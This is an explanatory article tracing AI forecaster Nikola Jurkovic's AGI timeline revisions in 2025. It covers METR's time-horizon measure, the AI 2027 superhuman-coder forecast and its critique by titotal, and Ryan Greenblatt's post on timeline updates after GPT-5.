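# Nikola Jurkovic's AGI timelines in 2025: the revisions and the evidence behind them

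## Jurkovic's forecast at the start of 2025: AGI by the end of 2027

Nikola Jurkovic is an AI forecaster who has worked at METR, a non-profit research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. According to METR's staff page *Nikola Jurkovic*, as of March 2026 Jurkovic was a member of technical staff working on evaluations, threat modelling and forecasting, and had a Harvard degree in Artificial Intelligence and Society. Jurkovic also co-wrote the timelines forecast for AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025.

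Jurkovic's best-known forecasts are about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Jurkovic defines AGI as an AI system that can do 95% of the remote labour that existed in 2022. At the start of 2025, Jurkovic expected AGI by the end of 2027. By the end of that year, Jurkovic expected it around the end of 2029, but by November 2026 the forecast was back to roughly the end of 2027.

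In this definition, remote labour is work that a person can do entirely through a computer, so nursing and plumbing don't count. The list of jobs is fixed as of 2022, so the bar does not rise as people hand tasks to machines and move on to new ones. The definition requires only that an AI be able to do the work, so an AI could meet it well before many employers had started using it.

### Medians and time horizons

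Jurkovic states these forecasts as medians. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. Someone whose median is the end of 2027 still sees a 50% chance that AGI comes later, and need not think 2027 is the most likely year. Of two people with the same median, one may be almost certain that AGI will come before 2032, while the other sees a one-in-five chance that it comes after 2050. Jurkovic wrote in a note on the forum LessWrong that medians somewhat oversimplify. In that note, Jurkovic mainly argued that people should talk about "timelines" and drop the phrase "your timelines". Jurkovic thought an adviser who expects AGI in four years should not help someone plan for ten without voicing the disagreement.

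Much of the later argument about these forecasts depends on a measure called the time horizon. METR introduced it in the paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* in March 2025, three months after Jurkovic forecast AGI by the end of 2027. The measure was designed to track AI progress over long periods. Benchmark scores can't do this because AI models soon master each benchmark and researchers replace it with a harder one, whose scores aren't comparable.

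METR put very different tasks on one scale by timing skilled people as they did them. Cotra (2026), who had already joined METR when writing *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recommends this as the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive. The easiest tasks were 66 small pieces of software work that take a person between one and 30 seconds. The hardest came from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research problems on which experts can still make progress after several hours.

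Each AI model then attempts the tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to its successes and failures. The curve has this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h the formula gives one half, so h is the length of task at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. For 80% success, (t/h)^β has to equal one quarter, which happens at a shorter task. In METR's data the 80% horizon was about five times shorter than the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and so an 80% horizon of about ten. (The minutes are always human minutes. The model itself may take far less time, or more.)

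The doubling time is how long the horizon of the best models takes to double. GPT-2, from 2019, managed tasks of about two seconds, and an early-2023 version of GPT-4 managed about five minutes. The horizon grew from two seconds to 50 minutes in six years, which is roughly ten and a half doublings. METR's fit to all the models gave one doubling every seven months, or growth of about 3.3 times a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on a later revision of the estimate. According to the same post, METR raised the possibility in its original report that the pace had been faster since 2024, with a doubling every three to five months, but this was based on only six data points.

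Time horizons are measured on software and reasoning tasks that are fairly tidy. METR's longer tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 on its "messiness" scale, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The people METR timed were also unfamiliar with the code. When METR asked outside contractors to repeat jobs that its own staff had done in their normal work, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, so a "50-minute task" may take ten minutes for somebody who knows the system. This gap should shrink for longer tasks, since even a newcomer spends only part of a month-long project learning the system. Cotra also notes that METR has fewer very long tasks, and that it more often has to guess how long these take humans.

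### The December 2024 post

Jurkovic set out the 2027 forecast on 22 December 2024, under the name Nikola, in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (2024), a post on the effective altruism movement's discussion forum (the EA Forum). The post is mostly advice. Jurkovic had led several small workshops on how to plan for an early AGI, and the post combines the thoughts of around 50 participants with a larger share of Jurkovic's own. It states the median at the top as a premise, which Jurkovic declined to spend time arguing for. Readers who want to know why Jurkovic chose 2027 have to judge the forecast by the post's dated story of how AGI would arrive.

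The story runs as follows:

- By the end of June 2025, the best AI scores about 85% on SWE-bench and about 1.1 on RE-Bench.
- By the end of 2025, AI assistants competently do most real software tasks that take a person two hours. Staff at AI companies ask the assistant first whenever they want a small code change or data analysis.
- By the end of 2026, AI agents competently do coding tasks that take several days. The US government, now convinced that AI decides national power, puts the companies under oversight close to nationalisation, and progress carries on at a similar pace because other nuclear powers are racing too.
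- From the start of 2027, AI agents make up most of each leading company's effective workforce, and managers mainly decide which research areas to assign them to.
- By the end of 2027, AGI exists. By the end of 2028, humans can no longer contribute to the technical side of the research.

Jurkovic's advice relied on this date. If humans would still be doing most of the research only through 2026, the urgent job was to find safe ways to hand research over to AI agents before then. Jurkovic told readers to skip preparatory career steps where they could, and to give less weight to any project that would produce results only after AGI, because AGI could do that work. Several of these recommendations get weaker with each year added to the median forecast.

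One of Jurkovic's two benchmark predictions was presumably about SWE-bench Verified, which AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* describes as 500 problems from real public code projects, checked by human annotators. The other was about RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution and the practical maximum is around 2. Jurkovic specified a score "at human budget", apparently meaning that the AI may spend no more than a human's work would cost, and expected a score of 1.1 to beat about 70% of human experts given eight hours. At the time, AI Digest was surveying forecasts for the end of 2025, and Jurkovic took part. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the benchmarks' starting scores and the survey's medians.

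| Benchmark | Best score before o3 | Best score after o3 | Jurkovic, for end of June 2025 | Survey median, for end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 71.7% | about 85% | 88% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | about 1.1 | 1.1 |

Jurkovic expected by midsummer roughly what the middle respondent expected by New Year's Eve. The levels were ordinary for people who follow the field, and it was the speed that stood out. (The best scores at the end of 2025 were 80.9% and 1.13.)

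The predictions about task length are harder to grade, because "competently" and "most" leave the required reliability open. METR later measured a 50% horizon of 50 minutes for February 2025. If that doubled every seven months, in line with the long-run trend, it would reach a little over two hours by the end of 2025. This is about the length of Jurkovic's two-hour tasks, but an assistant that fails half the time is hardly competent, and at 80% reliability the same trend gives less than half an hour. By the end of 2026 the 50% horizon would be about seven and a half hours, or one working day, while Jurkovic had predicted several. Reaching even two working days by then would require the horizon to double about every five months. On the seven-month trend, it would not reach a full working month until the middle of 2029, and handling tasks of that length is still well short of doing 95% of all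 remote labour. Jurkovic's forecast therefore required progress clearly faster than the long-run trend, either because the quick pace of 2024 was real or because AI would start to speed up AI research.

### What the benchmarks were worth as evidence

The post included a chart of predictions under three-year timelines. Jurkovic warned in the caption that the predictions coming true would not be strong evidence for such timelines, given the large disconnect between benchmark results and real-world effects. Jurkovic added soon afterwards that it would still be some evidence, with RE-Bench and AI companies' revenues counting most. The forecasts for OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer desktop) and Cybench (professional hacking competitions) were low largely because Jurkovic doubted that anyone would report results on them. Jurkovic also forecast OpenAI's danger ratings for its own models, giving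 an 80% chance that a model would reach "medium" for autonomy during 2025, 73% for "medium" in cybersecurity, and 37% for "high" on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

This caution followed an earlier exchange on LessWrong, in which Jurkovic guessed that by the time AI scored 90% on SWE-bench, it would be able to automate at least 40% of the machine-learning research workflow, and software progress would be at least 2.5 times faster. Another commenter objected that fixing bugs in public code is very unlike machine-learning research. Jurkovic later cut the estimates to about 15% automation and 25% faster progress, even though the milestone was getting closer.

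That helps explain an otherwise odd remark in the post. Two days before it appeared, OpenAI had announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and the best score on SWE-bench Verified had jumped by almost 17 percentage points. Forecasts that people sent to the survey after the announcement were generally more bullish, AI Digest reports. Jurkovic wrote that o3 had prompted little change, because the timelines were already short. This is reasonable as far as it goes: somebody who already expects rapid progress learns less from seeing it than somebody who doesn't. Yet Jurkovic's forecasts did not all stand still. On 20 December, the day of the announcement, Jurkovic edited the LessWrong comment to bring the expected date of 90% on SWE-bench Verified forward from August 2025 to May. Jurkovic gave no reason for the edit, though o3 is the obvious candidate. The benchmark forecast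 moved by three months and the AGI median hardly at all, which is what one would expect from a forecaster who treats benchmarks as loosely connected to AGI. (The May date also sits a little awkwardly beside the post's 85% by the end of June.)

### Superintelligence in 2029, and an offer to bet

Few readers on the EA Forum disputed the benchmark predictions. One asked whether AGI was so near that the outcome was already settled and an individual could do nothing to change it. Jurkovic answered that many research areas and policy efforts still had room for more people. Jurkovic added that the problem might be harder to influence if AGI was close, but each extra person would also be a larger share of the total effort.

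The sharpest challenge came from Vasco Grilo, a commenter who regularly bets against short timelines. Grilo asked for Jurkovic's median date for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), as defined by the forecasting site Metaculus, and offered to bet against it if it fell in 2027. Jurkovic gave a median of about mid-2029, mainly because something such as a treaty, a pause in development, sabotage or a war might interrupt the normal course of events.

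The year and a half between the median dates for AGI and superintelligence is compatible with the story in the post, in which company staff expect superintelligence soon after AGI, because the gap between two medians can be longer than the delay a forecaster thinks most likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence follows AGI after six months in 70% of possible futures, and that a treaty or a war delays it for decades in the other 30%. The overall chance of superintelligence then reaches 50% six months after the chance of AGI reaches about 71%, since 0.7 × 0.71 is roughly 0.5. A forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2027 might well give it 71% by the end of 2028, which would put the median for superintelligence in mid-2029.

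Jurkovic had allowed for the same disruptions in a footnote to the definition of AGI, writing that once AI automates AI research, it will soon satisfy practically every definition of AGI, barring coordinated slowdowns or catastrophes. Jurkovic attached no such condition to the 2027 median for AGI, so it is unclear how far Jurkovic accounted for a slowdown before AGI in that forecast.

Grilo then offered a bet with a mid-2029 deadline, and Jurkovic declined. Jurkovic doubted that such bets make sense when nobody knows whether people will be alive after superintelligence, whether money will keep its value, or whether anyone will honour the agreement. Jurkovic also thought that people in AI safety should avoid debt because it can keep them from holding a security clearance. In January 2025 Grilo offered more generous terms. If the Metaculus question resolved with a date by the end of 2029, Grilo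 would pay Jurkovic $10,000 in January 2025 dollars, and otherwise Jurkovic would pay Grilo the same amount. Grilo was willing to move the deadline further in Jurkovic's favour to allow for the risk of extinction. Jurkovic did not accept the offer in the thread.

The objection about money has some merit. If a dollar is worth v times as much to the winner after superintelligence as it would be in a world without it, a bet at even stakes breaks even for Jurkovic when the chance of superintelligence by the deadline is 1/(1 + v). If v is 1, that chance is 50%, and Jurkovic's median of mid-2029 implied slightly more than 50% by the end of 2029. If v is one quarter, the required chance is 80%, so Jurkovic could reasonably decline the bet while believing every date in the post.

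## April to July 2025: a superhuman coder by 2028, and a move from three years to four

By March 2025, Jurkovic's median for AGI had moved from about three years away to about four, which put it in early 2029. Jurkovic reported the change in a comment on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and called METR's new time-horizon paper a big part of the reason. In April, Jurkovic and several co-authors published a forecast for an earlier milestone, the superhuman coder, for which Jurkovic's median was 2028.

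*AI 2027 Six Months Later* (FutureSearch, 2025) wrongly dates the comment to July 2025 and lists it among the ways forecasters had changed their minds since AI 2027. Jurkovic wrote it under METR's March announcement of the paper, so the April forecast came after the move to four years. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that took part in the April forecast and had the latest median, counted the move as light evidence for its own view, but the move doesn't support that view once it is dated correctly.

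Jurkovic's comment came about four months before METR published a randomised trial of AI tools in July, so the published result cannot have prompted it. In the trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools (246 tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 40%). Eli Lifland, Jurkovic's main co-author, moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 in July, partly because of this "downlift", according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. A later METR study found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times faster, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports.

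### Why a steep trend made the forecast later

Many readers took the time-horizon paper as a reason to expect AGI sooner. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led AI 2027, called it probably the most important single piece of evidence about AGI timelines. He and Lifland calculated that a slightly accelerating version of the trend would reach AGI in 2028. Jurkovic, who co-wrote the paper with Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, came to expect AGI later.

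Jurkovic's comment did not explain why, but it was probably because he already expected AGI by the end of 2027. The six-year trend in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* is slower than that, with agents able to do many week-long tasks in two to four years and month-long projects by the end of the decade.

Jurkovic also reported a narrower distribution, with less probability on very long timelines. This fits the same evidence, because when a trend is steeply exponential, measurement errors have little effect on the arrival date. If METR's horizons are ten times too long, the trend needs another 3.3 doublings, which adds about two years at seven months each. Another commenter explained the change differently, suggesting that the best reason to think language models would never reach AGI was that they lose coherence on long tasks, and that METR had now shown them steadily getting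 better at staying coherent.

A reader questioned the four-year median because four more years of the trend would give 50% reliability only on tasks of about 256 hours, or six working weeks, while people hold jobs for years. Jurkovic replied that the trend would probably speed up before 2029, because AI would start to accelerate AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. Some planning skill might also carry over from one-week tasks to one-year tasks, so that models would pass through those doublings very quickly. The four-year median therefore still required progress faster than the long-run trend. A lot depended on whether the quick pace of 2024 would last, since METR found that fitting only the 2024 and 2025 models moved the predicted date for month-long tasks forward by about two and a half years, more than twice the size of Jurkovic's one-year revision.

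### Extending the time-horizon trend

The April forecast quantified both of those accelerations. In *Timelines Forecast*, written with FutureSearch, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when the leading AI company would have a superhuman coder internally. By their definition, the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, each doing the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. This is a lower bar than automating all of AI research, because the AI doesn't have to decide which research to do.

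Their simpler method extends METR's trend until it reaches the horizon a superhuman coder would need. It goes as follows, with Jurkovic's median parameters and 80% ranges:

1. Start from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. (Dividing its 50% horizon by five gives a rougher ten minutes.)
2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's estimate was 1.5 months of working time, or about 250 hours, with a range from 16 hours to two working years.
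3. Set the current doubling time at 4.5 months (2.5 to 9), a compromise between the seven months of the long-run trend and the 3.5 months since 2024.
4. Decide whether the doubling time changes. Jurkovic gave a 50% chance that it stays constant, 40% that each doubling takes 10% less time than the previous one ("superexponential" growth), and 10% that each takes 10% more.
5. Add about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtract about one month because companies have better models internally than the ones they release.
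6. Shorten the result to allow for AI speeding up AI research along the way. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 5.5 times as fast (2 to 20). The model treats algorithms as half of AI progress and computing power as the other half, so only half of the total speeds up.

A computer then draws values from these ranges thousands of times and records when each simulated future gets a superhuman coder.

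The medians give a feel for what drives the answer. Going from 15 minutes to 250 hours is a thousandfold increase, or ten doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, they take 45 months and end in December 2028. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

which is 29 months for n = 10, ending in August 2027. Help from AI brings both dates forward, and Jurkovic's median from this method came out in 2027.

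Lifland's did too, even though Lifland required a horizon of ten years, 80 times Jurkovic's. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real work, but a much longer one on METR's tasks because of how METR timed people. Reaching ten years takes about 16 doublings, six more than Jurkovic's threshold. At a constant pace, those six add 28 months. In the superexponential case they add less than eight, because the later doublings are so short. Much of the agreement between Jurkovic and Lifland under this method therefore comes from the curve they both used.

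### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on their other method. It starts from the date when AI "saturates" RE-Bench, meaning a score of 1.5, roughly what the best human could get in eight hours on each task. The best score in April 2025 was about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past records, which reached 1.5 sometime in 2026. Jurkovic's own 80% range was August 2025 to November 2026, while Lifland and FutureSearch allowed until the start of 2031. (No AI had reached 1.5 by the end of 2025.)

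An AI that saturates RE-Bench would still fall well short of an engineer at an AI company, because RE-Bench tasks are short, involve little existing code and come with a scoring function that the AI can consult at any time. So the forecasters listed the remaining gaps, ordered them so that each milestone is strictly harder than the one before, and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress.

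| Gap to close after RE-Bench | Jurkovic | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon: month-long tasks at 80% reliability | 16 | 18 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity: codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops: vague goals and no ready-made tests | 3 | 6 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects that depend on each other | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Specialisation in an AI company's own projects | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
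| Cost and speed | 6 | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians, in months | 32.6 | 42.5 | 74.6 |

Jurkovic's 16 months for the time horizon come from about five doublings at three months each, starting from an 80% horizon of roughly two and a half hours. Adding the medians gives only a rough guide, because the result generally differs from the median of the total and all the ranges are wide. Jurkovic's range for the time-horizon gap alone was one to 125 months. But the sums show roughly how the method works. Saturation in early 2026 plus 33 months would be late 2028, and the speed-up from AI moves Jurkovic's median earlier, to 2027.

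Jurkovic's reasoning looks weakest on the feedback gap. Jurkovic estimated that letting an AI make several attempts and keep the best one was worth four to eight months of progress on RE-Bench, and that this was about a third of the full gap, which makes the gap 12 to 24 months. Jurkovic expected AI to have closed about half of that gap by the time it could handle very long tasks. That leaves six to 12 months, but Jurkovic entered a median of three. Jurkovic also found that AI lagged on METR's messier tasks by 15 months for tasks under an hour and seven months for longer ones, both more than three months. Jurkovic described the three-month median as mostly an intuitive guess, and hoped that training on tasks with clear answers would generalise to tasks without them.

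### From 2028 to 2033

The forecasters then adjusted for things the models leave out, such as geopolitics and the wider economy. These are their medians for the superhuman coder, with 80% ranges:

| | Jurkovic | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
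| Overall forecast | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Jurkovic and Lifland differ partly in how much they trusted the models. Jurkovic added about a year to the model results. The AI Futures Project explains that Lifland added two or three years because the model might be flawed or incomplete, and because other ways of estimating the date mostly gave later dates.

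FutureSearch disagreed about the gaps. It expected AI to reach month-long tasks slightly sooner after RE-Bench than Jurkovic did, and almost all of its extra years come from the gaps after that. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch called feedback loops the biggest crux. If a software task takes a person six months, Schwarz argued, researchers will struggle to build an AI that does it in much less than six months, since they need about that long to produce training examples or check the output. FutureSearch also noted in the April forecast that AI agents on RE-Bench had called the scoring function 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, so its absence would hurt the agents' performance more.

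Jurkovic and Lifland assumed that the number of lines of code an AI can handle grows with its time horizon. Schwarz thought that a 20,000-line change to a 500,000-line codebase was a different kind of task, and might need new training data that is slow to make. FutureSearch expected the price of running a model to fall about tenfold a year, while Lifland and Jurkovic relied on an estimate of about fiftyfold. FutureSearch's large allowance for "anything else" was mainly for coordination, which includes deciding which approach to try first, dividing the work among the agents and combining the results.

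In February 2025, before any of this was public, Kokotajlo moved from a 2027 median for AGI, held since 2022, to 2028, and gave the benchmarks-and-gaps argument of Lifland and Jurkovic as the main reason. Kokotajlo added that earlier events, such as the slowdown in pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text), had probably made the argument convincing. Lifland had moved in the opposite direction in December 2024, from an AGI median of 2035 to 2032, because of early versions of the same model. The model thus brought two forecasters with quite different starting points closer together.

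### titotal's critique of the model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. Several of its objections apply directly to Jurkovic's numbers.

One concerns the superexponential curve, to which Jurkovic gave a 40% probability. In the formula above, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so infinitely many doublings take only 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite around the end of 2028 whatever its starting value, and by then it has passed any horizon a superhuman coder might need. When one reader set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely arrival year for superhuman coders was still 2026, though the median moved to 2035. titotal also showed that a different accelerating curve fits METR's data just as well and gives a horizon of only a few months in 2030. If the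 horizon instead keeps doubling every seven months, as in METR's trend, AI reaches Jurkovic's threshold in 2031.

Lifland answered that the 40% or 45% should not stay the same if the starting horizon changes, because the case for acceleration is stronger at long horizons. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025), in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, went further and said they should have given superexponential growth more weight. They argue that very long tasks mostly test general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can do a 1,000-year task needs little more skill to do a 2,000-year one. This seems plausible for very long tasks, but it gives much less reason to expect acceleration between 15 minutes and Jurkovic's threshold of six weeks.

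titotal also ran Jurkovic's version of the model backwards. It implied that AI progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic had estimated that AI assistance was making algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. Here titotal had found a real mistake. The code was supposed to grow the *extra* speed from AI exponentially, and instead grew the whole multiplier. With Jurkovic's values, which go from 1.1 now to 5.5 at the superhuman coder, the multiplier halfway there should be

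1 + 0.1 × √(4.5 / 0.1) ≈ 1.67

but the code used 1.1 × √(5.5 / 1.1) ≈ 2.46. The simulated AI was therefore helping far too much, far too early.

The RE-Bench dates had weaker support than the forecasters' write-up suggested. The simulation used each forecaster's own range instead of the fitted curve, and Jurkovic's most likely dates fell in the second half of 2025, before the curve's 80% range began. Lifland defended adjusting a fit by judgement but agreed that the write-up should have made this clear, and that the model might be better without RE-Bench. A December 2025 disclaimer states that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

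Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 and estimated the effect of the coding mistake at about nine months. After all the corrections that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, prompted, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder under the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

These results all use Lifland's parameters, and the published reruns include no new figures for Jurkovic. A rough calculation from Jurkovic's medians suggests that correcting the coding mistake would move the forecast by only four or five months, because Jurkovic expected less help from AI and assumed fewer doublings were needed. The largest of the other corrections, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, added 13 months for Lifland. If it added as much for Jurkovic, the corrected median would be in 2028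 or early 2029, close to Jurkovic's existing overall forecast of 2028.

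## August 2025: GPT-5 and Ryan Greenblatt's post on timelines

On 20 August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5, Ryan Greenblatt published *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, which became the main public argument about what the model implied for AGI timelines. Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives his own forecasts in the post. Jurkovic's forecast had already moved from three years to four in March, and Jurkovic does not seem to have said publicly how GPT-5 affected it.

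### GPT-5's time horizon

METR tested GPT-5 before its release and found the longest time horizon of any model so far.

| Model | Public release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |

GPT-5's time horizon at 50% reliability was about 25% longer than Grok 4's, a small difference compared with the uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 was 1 to 4.5 hours at 50% reliability and 8 to 65 minutes at 80%. According to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

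According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes therefore doesn't mean that it had an even chance on every task of about that length.

GPT-5's results fell slightly short of Jurkovic's predictions. It scored about 75% on SWE-bench Verified; Jurkovic had expected 85% by the end of June. Jurkovic's April parameters imply an 80% horizon of about 32 minutes by early August, and GPT-5 reached 25. That shortfall is well within the measurement error. Restarting the April calculation from 25 minutes, with a constant pace and everything else unchanged, moves the date of a 250-hour horizon only from December 2028 to January 2029. GPT-5's score alone therefore gave Jurkovic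 little reason to revise anything.

Some readers saw a bigger problem for AI 2027. A chart published with the scenario included an accelerating curve that reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 was more than three doublings short of that, with less than five months left. One of the forecast's co-authors replied that the curve was a simplified version of the model, and that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the simulated futures in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, but agreed that events were running behind the scenario.

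### Greenblatt's argument

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt had thought that progress might be much faster than this, and that a 50% horizon of eight hours by August was plausible. His main reason was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Companies were still using little computing power for it, so they could scale it up quickly, and OpenAI had perhaps not yet tried hard to apply it to long software tasks. He also thought larger pretraining runs might start to produce gains. Companies did then scale up reinforcement learning, and several trained models with far more computing power than GPT-4, but the best horizon was still almost two doublings short of eight hours.

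Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the long run. Growth in 2025 was therefore roughly 50% faster than the long-run rate. But he noted that a single jump with o3 might account for the difference, and METR's figures fit that explanation. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in late February and o3 in mid-April, the horizon went from about 50 minutes to 92, nearly doubling in seven weeks. It then took 16 weeks to grow by another 49%, a doubling time of almost 200 days. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, so the jump counts towards 2025 only because Greenblatt dated models by their public release.

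For the next two years or so, he expected a doubling about every 170 days. The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the target horizon divided by the current one, so the rest of the forecast is simple arithmetic:

| | Two weeks of work, 50% reliability | One month of work, 80% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's horizon | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Target | 80 hours | about 167 hours |
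| Increase needed | 35-fold | 400-fold |
| Doublings | 5.1 | 8.6 |
| Time at 170 days each | 2.4 years | 4.0 years |
| Date reached | around the start of 2028 | August 2029 |

The second date is quite sensitive to the assumed pace. A doubling every 135 days would bring it forward to October 2028, while the long-run pace of one every 210 days would put it in July 2030. The uncertainty in GPT-5's score matters less, moving the date by up to nine months either way. Greenblatt was not very confident in a four-year extrapolation. He expected growth in computing power to slow towards the end of that period, and thought horizons might be growing faster than exponentially by then.

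Month-long tasks matter in this argument because Greenblatt thought AI might start to speed up AI research substantially around when it could do them. He guessed that getting from 80% reliability on month-long benchmark tasks to AI that can do all research engineering would take around two more years, and that automating the rest of the research would take another three months to a year and a half. Adding these estimates to August 2029 puts full automation of AI R&D between late 2031 and early 2033.

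Greenblatt began 2025 giving a 25% chance to full automation by the start of 2029, and he cut this to about 15%. His estimate for the start of 2033 fell from 50% to 45%. It fell less because the evidence from 2025 made a sudden acceleration less likely, but also made it less likely that progress had begun to level off soon after GPT-4. This gave more support to extrapolating a fairly fast trend for years.

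Greenblatt's 15% is a little hard to derive from the reasons he gave. He put the chance of 80% reliability on month-long tasks by the start of 2028 at about 25%, since task length would have to double every 96 days. Even if that happened, he thought full automation by the start of 2029 was unlikely. If "unlikely" means less than half, this route contributes less than 12.5%. The rest has to come from futures in which AI reaches month-long tasks during 2028 and automates everything else within months. That would probably take a major breakthrough, which Greenblatt did expect in most futures with full automation before 2028. The difference is small, though, and he had put a question mark after the 25%.

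### Objections from readers

A reader on Redwood Research's site asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into one release. The reader wrote that OpenAI might have built GPT-5 as the smallest model that could match its competitors, so that it could undercut Anthropic on price, and might have wanted to avoid alarming the public while it worked on better models. Greenblatt replied that most of his update did not come from GPT-5. The release had prompted him to write up what he had learned during the year, and he suggested that a title about 2025 "as of GPT-5" would have been more accurate.

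His earlier predictions support this answer. Shortly before the release, he had forecast a 50% horizon of 2.75 hours for GPT-5 and regarded anything above six hours as a sign of unusually fast progress. The result was only 17% below his forecast. By then he had become more doubtful about rapid progress, partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 had performed somewhat worse than he would have expected if reinforcement learning on software tasks gave easy gains.

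The objection does weaken a smaller part of the argument. Greenblatt believed that GPT-5 probably did not use a much better pretrained model than its predecessors, and took this as some evidence that OpenAI saw weak returns from pretraining. But a company that wants a cheap product will keep its model small even if pretraining returns are strong. Another reader pointed out that a small model may have had just as much pretraining, because a company can train it for longer on more data.

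Other readers worried that so many forecasts now relied on METR's time horizons. One called them the best data available for extrapolation, but added that they were still a single dataset and might not mean what people thought. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), even its enlarged set had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so the tests can't check Greenblatt's targets of 80 and 167 hours. METR considers the choice of tasks a more important source of uncertainty than its statistical methods. Greenblatt acknowledged the tests' limits in a footnote, where he asked readers to imagine a longer and harder version, since the existing tests might stop working at around eight hours.

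A related complaint was that SWE-bench and METR's tasks cover only a narrow part of software engineering. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes evidence for this from the same summer. When METR gave an AI agent some of the real jobs from its trial with open-source developers, the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. Greenblatt's forecast already allows for a gap between benchmark results and real work, which is the main reason he puts two years between month-long benchmark tasks and automated research engineering. It is unclear whether two years is enough, and he offered little evidence for that number.

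Several commenters thought progress might be faster than he expected. One argued that companies could automatically generate huge numbers of training tasks for software engineering, and that better AI would then help collect better ones. Another doubted that the trend would stay exponential, because people do long projects as a series of short tasks, and a team of AI agents could do the same once it was good enough at deciding what to do next. A third replied that being able to do every part of a project does not mean knowing what the parts are. Reinforcement learning also gets harder as tasks get longer. If a task takes a human eight months, an AI might need more than two months to finish one attempt, which would make a two-month doubling time hard to sustain. That resembles Schwarz's argument about feedback loops, although AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster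 than people.

### A moderate shift, and Kokotajlo's move to the end of 2029

Greenblatt later wrote that some people had overestimated how far his views had moved, and that they had changed only moderately. He said that his median for full automation of AI R&D had gone from about January 2032 to January 2034 over the year. The date by which he gave it a 25% chance had gone from about July 2028 to July 2030, and he thought this earlier date might be the more important of the two. (One reader agreed, because safety work has to be ready before the median date if AI might arrive early.)

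A two-year shift is somewhat larger than the August post suggests. In August he put his starting median at the beginning of 2033, a year later than in the clarification. He explained that he had partly reconstructed the start-of-year dates afterwards, and that his exact numbers varied over time. The dates he ended up with do agree with the August probabilities, though.

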